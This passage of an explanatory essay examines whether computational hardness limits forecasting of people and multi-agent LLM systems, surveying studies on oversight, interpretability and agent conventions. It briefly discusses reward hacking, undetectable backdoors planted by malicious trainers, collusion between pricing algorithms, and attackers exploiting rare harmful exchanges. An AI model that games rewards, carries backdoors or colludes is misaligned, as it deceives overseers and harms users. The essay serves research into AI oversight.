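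To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades had been much better or worse than predicted. They divided prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose that, among children with identical records, half have a grade average of 2.0 and half have 4.0. The best forecast is 3.0, and its mean squared error of 1 is irreducible. An algorithm that predicts 2.5 has an error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

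The interviews revealed three sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after the last data were collected. One girl's father died, and a boy predicted to average 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. Other influences went unrecorded, such as an elderly neighbor who got a girl ready for school every morning. Some measurements were too coarse. One girl answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest available answer, but their relationship involved physical fights and calls to the police.

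"Irreducible" error here means error that no model using these variables could remove. Adding a question about helpful neighbors would reduce this error, but it might also increase learning error, because 2,121 families are too few to learn what thousands of variables do. With only 1,000 variables, a linear model with a term for each variable and each pair of variables has 500,500 coefficients.

Many outcomes besides grades are hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same survey. The median R² was 0.03, and the typical gain over a single-variable model was only 0.01. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model using only sex and height at age nine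 did nearly as well as the best model. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), the best model of individual lifespan had an R² of 0.013.

These studies used conventional machine learning. Newer AI can help when it gives access to a new kind of information. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, which contain information that a standard questionnaire would miss.

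### Separating the causes of error

Low accuracy can result from missing information, chance, too few examples or too little computation. The best attempt to separate these causes is a contest to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used survey data on about a thousand people with known outcomes. Some of the researchers also used government records for four million people. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted.

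The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59, partly because births were more common in the survey sample. A model using only one survey question, about whether and when people intended to have children, scored 0.64. On the register data, a language model given life histories as text and a transformer trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57, slightly below an ensemble of decision trees. The contest ended in October 2024, so it didn't test more recent models.

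| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Train on more people | Little gain beyond about 100,000 people in the registers or 1,000 in the survey |
| Missing information | Add register forecasts to the survey model | F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on comparable data |
| Unsuitable methods | Combine the best models | No gain |
| Chance | Simulate conception and pregnancy | Highest possible F1 between 0.86 and 0.96 |

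In the simulation, couples who wanted a child started trying at once, and only biological chance and failed contraception made the outcome uncertain. Real couples separate, change their minds or lose their jobs, so the true limit on predictability is probably lower. But the simulation also treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as random. Some of these might be predictable from medical data, which would raise the limit.

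None of these studies traces a limit on predictability to computational hardness. Limits derived from Fano's inequality apply even to a forecaster with unlimited computing power, so they cannot be due to hardness. The Twitter and birth simulations are easy to run, and random draws limit how well their outcomes can be predicted.

An estimated limit on predictability could still reflect computational hardness rather than chance. The million bits from the pseudorandom generator described earlier come from a 256-bit seed, so their true entropy rate is at most 0.00026 bits per symbol. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from the first few hundred bits and predict the rest. But the estimation program would find no more repetition in the bits than in coin tosses, so it would give an entropy rate of about one bit per symbol and a maximum accuracy of about 50%.

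To attribute a limit on prediction to computational hardness, researchers would need to show that a slow method succeeds on the same data where every known fast one fails, as exhaustive search does for small hidden cliques. In the contest to predict births, very different methods got similar scores, which suggests that they had found most of the pattern available to them. This evidence is not conclusive, because if births depended on a noisy parity of many variables, all those methods would miss it and still get similar scores.

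## Do hardness results describe multi-agent AI systems?

Researchers have not traced any measured limit on predicting people to computational hardness, but some writers expect hardness to make AI systems unpredictable. For a population of AI agents, such as assistants that bargain with one another on behalf of their users, the argument needs four premises:

1. Predicting interacting agents is intractable in the worst case.
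2. Deployed systems of AI agents produce hard instances.
3. What overseers need to know is among the hard observables.
4. No approximation, simulation or monitoring that overseers can afford is good enough.

The first premise is well supported, assuming that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast algorithms. Even agents that only imitate a majority can form a computer. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) could follow the same rule, so predicting them is at least as hard in the worst case. The other three premises are claims about real systems, which theorems alone can't establish.

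Published arguments often draw conclusions about AI directly from a theorem. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues that any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, must be computationally universal, and that nobody can therefore fully predict or control it. It concludes that misalignment is inevitable and recommends a diversity of competing AI systems, so that no single one dominates. But universality guarantees only that some inputs are hard. The recommendation also relies on a forecast of how a population of universal systems will behave. A defender could reply that this forecast is only statistical, but many of the forecasts that overseers need are statistical too.

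*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) is more cautious. It derives autonomy from irreducibility but concedes that proving a physical system irreducible is difficult and that its framework often assumes unlimited computing resources.

### Theorems about verification, learning and agreement

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on Rice's theorem. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, suppose an agent runs an arbitrary program and sends a forbidden message if the program ever stops. The agent is safe exactly when the program runs forever, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

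This doesn't apply to an agent with a fixed time limit, since a checker could in principle run it on every input. Developers can also build systems that are easy to check, so they don't need to be able to check every possible program. If a payment system rejects all transfers above $10,000, no agent that pays through it can make a larger transfer, however unpredictable the agent is.

A second argument, about learning, comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who claim in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. Their learner is given examples of situations paired with behaviors, and has to find a program of limited length that picks suitable behaviors slightly more often than chance. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) objects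 that the examples in the proof can come from any samplable distribution, while the claim is about human behavior. Those distributions include the output of a secure cipher, which no efficient learner could predict but which doesn't resemble human behavior.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, comes closer to the multi-agent case. In this framework, N agents, some of them human, exchange messages until they approximately agree on M objectives with high probability. Nayebi proved that the communication they need grows with M and N, so agreement on every human value would be intractable. Faster computers don't help, because the obstacle is the number of bits the agents must exchange. How serious this is depends on how easily they can exchange bits, and a training set of 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) already contains hundreds of trillions of bits. The theorem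 is also about how hard it is for agents to agree, which differs from how hard they are to predict, since two agents who will never agree may be very easy to predict.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models to give answers that people rate highly. *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that no such method can represent diverse values, withstand attacks and remain computationally feasible all at once. This claim, too, is about achieving alignment rather than forecasting what agents do.

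### Do deployed agents produce hard instances?

The best reason to think hardness results describe multi-agent AI systems is that people give AI agents hard problems. Suppose one agent looks for a schedule that satisfies hundreds of constraints, and another orders supplies only if the first succeeds. To predict whether the second agent will order supplies, a forecaster may have to solve the scheduling problem. Influence between agents is also often one-way, as in the one-way majority networks whose prediction is PSPACE-complete.

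But the agents are computationally limited too. If the scheduling problem is intractable, an agent will stop when it reaches its compute limit, and an exact copy with the same inputs and random choices would stop at the same point. Simulating 1,000 agents that each work for an hour takes about 1,000 agent-hours, which may be a lot of computation but is not exponential. There may still be no method that uses less computation, but that is a claim of irreducibility.

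In experiments with simple tasks, populations of LLM agents often settle quickly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired up 24 copies of a model at random. Both agents in a pair chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. A single letter still became the shared convention, by round 15 for three of the four models. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

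A single agent's first choice was a poor predictor of the winning letter. When the options were Q and M, one model initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from an even split. But after two failed interactions, agents switched to M 85% of the time when their partner had just chosen it, and to Q only 45% of the time in the mirror-image situation. Such differences gave M an advantage as the interactions continued.

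*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) showed how to forecast the winner anyway. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions can have only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers measured the model's choice probabilities for each memory and ran simulations from a table of those probabilities instead of the model. The simulations closely reproduced the behavior of real LLM agents. Larger populations were more predictable. In one case, the same word won 63% of the time in small groups and every time in the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, and a few combinations failed to reach consensus in large populations. Equations for an infinitely large population explained both the predictability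 and the failures to reach consensus.

Each of these populations used a single model, and its agents chose between two words. With ten words, an agent could have about ten billion different memories, so a forecaster could no longer measure them all and would have to find regularities among them.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by February 2, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of its agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the statistical regularities of human communities on Moltbook, but notes continuing debate about how many humans use it.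 Attention was very unequal, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of upvotes, according to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

These regularities could help someone forecast averages, but they may not result from interaction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that Moltbook may be largely a "thin simulacrum" of human online behavior, without sustained exchange. If the agents mostly ignore one another, Moltbook is weak evidence about whether interacting agents are predictable.

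### What overseers need to know

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies risks under headings such as miscoordination, conflict, collusion and destabilizing dynamics. Overseers need different forecasts for different risks. One of the report's case studies is collusion between pricing algorithms at German gas stations. A regulator can look for such collusion in average profit margins, without predicting any particular price. Conflict, however, may depend on what two particular agents do on one occasion.

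*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of forecast on the same system. The study simulated 9,600 groups of 32 LLM agents, each with its own persona. Each group discussed a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds, and links between agents were friendly or unfriendly. The forecasting model calculates each agent's probability of agreeing from its own leaning and its neighbors' opinions, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly neighbors.

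The table shows the model's accuracy on political statements that El and colleagues did not use to fit it. Their score weights changed and unchanged opinions equally, so always predicting "no change" from one round to the next scores 50%. The last two columns are for forecasts made from the initial opinions alone.

| LLM | Next round | All eight rounds | "No change" for all eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
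| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 76% | 65% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 71% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 68% | 63% |

A mixed group of 64 agents running on two stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was about as predictable. The fitted models were in the ordered phase rather than at a critical point, which helps explain why weak initial opinions hardened into consensus or opposing camps.

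El and colleagues could predict the mix of outcomes across groups better than the outcome of a particular group. They sorted groups by whether the initial majority survived, weakened or changed sides, and by whether evenly split groups stayed split. The predicted share of each outcome was off by about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics. But when they ran the same group four times with identical personas, question and links, the runs often ended differently, so chance limits how accurately a single group's outcome can be predicted.

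Better predictions of individual agents don't always improve the forecast for the group. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalyzed 9,455 groups of LLM agents. Information about neighbors improved predictions for individual agents in all 16 settings, but its benefit for group forecasts depended on which questions and networks were new.

Small errors in predicting each agent can accumulate in a forecast of the group. Suppose a model's probabilities differ from the true ones by a relative entropy, a standard measure of mismatch, of 0.001 per agent per round. If agents choose independently within each round, the total for 32 agents over eight rounds is 0.256. The general bound that Itkin uses guarantees only that the predicted average share of A is within √(0.256/2), or 36 percentage points, of the true average. The actual error may be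 much smaller, so the group forecast needs its own test.

Choosing between designs can be easier than predicting how well each will perform. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 81% better on financial analysis to 70% worse on sequential planning. A regression on measured properties of the systems had a cross-validated R² of only 0.37, but it identified the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations. Extrapolating from small teams is risky because accuracy on reasoning tasks can fall sharply once a team grows past its best size (*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

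Rare failures are the strongest reason to think that overseers need hard forecasts. Suppose agents cause serious harm in one conversation in ten million. A test of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a service that handles a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that when there are many possible states and few samples, training neglects rare, harmful states, so some reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) is inevitable. The paper recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

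A failure can be rare without being computationally hard to predict. Suppose it requires three events in a row, each with a probability of one in 1,000. Estimating its frequency to within about 17% by ordinary sampling takes roughly 33 billion runs. Testers may be able to save the runs in which the first event happened, restart from those, and do the same for the second event. They then need only 100,000 runs per stage for similar precision. This only works if they know which events lead to the failure.

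### Can a cheaper model replace the agents?

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, predicted the behavior of 1,000 agents by questioning agents one at a time. Each agent saw a political post and the number of its contacts who had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. For each number m of sharing contacts out of k, they asked the model 200 times and recorded the probability of sharing, f(m, k). An agent decides again whenever another contact shares the post, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

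F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(m, k)].

If f is 0.1 for one sharing contact, 0.2 for two and 0.3 for three, then F(3, k) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Baumann and Starnini put F into standard equations for cascades on random networks. The equations closely predicted how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to reach most of the network.

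The forecasts failed when they ignored how many contacts an agent had. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, forecasts from a model that used only the fraction of contacts who had shared the post were off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average for the final spread.

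Baumann and Starnini point out that their success was unsurprising, because the agents had no memory and responded only to the post, m and k. The agents also couldn't undo a decision to share, so a cascade among 1,000 agents had to stop within 1,000 rounds. This rules out the long-running clocks and circuits that PSPACE-hardness proofs for majority networks use.

Even in this simple setting, the measurements took about two million queries per post. If agents' responses also depended on which contacts had shared the post, an agent with 50 contacts could face 2^50 situations, or about 10^15. Forecasters would then have to assume that agents respond in some regular way, and the forecast's accuracy would depend on how well that assumption held.

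Overseers could also look inside the agents. Interpretability researchers search for circuits, which are small parts of a neural network that account for a particular behavior. In 2025 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, and that some remain so even when an approximate answer is enough. They also identified more modest questions that are tractable. Their proofs cover networks whose weights encode hard problems, and trained networks may be easier to search.

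A practical method can also settle for a circuit that may not be the smallest. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for which the computation needed grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it examines in the model. If P ≠ NP, no method this fast can always find the smallest circuit, but a larger one may be enough to reveal a problem.

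### When agents or attackers adapt

An agent that learns a forecast about itself can make the forecast wrong. If a forecaster announces whether an agent will buy something and the agent always does the opposite, no amount of computing power will make the forecast correct. Keeping the forecast secret solves this problem, unless the agent can work out the forecast for itself.

Public forecasts of averages can still be accurate. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a self-fulfilling forecast exists if people's reaction to the forecast is continuous. Suppose agents avoid a server they expect to be crowded, so that the share using it is 80% minus half the announced share. A forecast of 53.3% then comes true. A computer can quickly find such a value for a single quantity, but finding values for many linked quantities is the general fixed-point problem, which can take exponentially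 many evaluations.

Adversaries can also join the population. After a group had settled on one of two letters, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. With one model, groups abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents. A forecaster who has measured the tipping point can predict whether a known minority will succeed, but may be badly wrong if they miss a small one.

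Attackers make worst-case results more relevant because they choose the instance. Suppose a harmful exchange happens by chance in one conversation in a trillion. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen about once every three years, but an attacker who discovers the exchange can repeat it every day. Finding one such exchange may be as hard for the attacker as for the overseer, but the overseer has to find all of them.

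Someone who trains a model can deliberately create a hard instance. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model. This is the clearest way for a deployed system to contain a hard instance, but it requires an adversary who controls training.

Errors that many agents share make averages less predictable. Suppose each of 1,000 agents makes a mistake 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the share of agents making one has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.2 points, and adding more agents barely reduces it. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) reports a simulation in which increasing the population from 100 to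 500 agents lowered a diversity score from 43% to 33%. A different design kept the score at 57% with 500 agents. Sharing a model also helps overseers, because testing one copy can reveal a weakness in all of them.

Other factors also make hard cases less likely in deployed systems. Shared conventions narrow the range of agents' behavior. Developers tend to discard agents that behave unreliably, much as natural selection removes proteins that fold badly, but failures too rare to appear in tests remain. Developers can also choose rules that make outcomes easier to predict. For example, if the rules give agents a shared potential function, noise in their payoffs often prevents extremely long paths. If an exchange rejects orders priced more than 5% away from the previous day's close, prices can't move further than that in a day, whatever the trading agents compute. But this limit doesn't help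 an overseer predict which agents will lose money.
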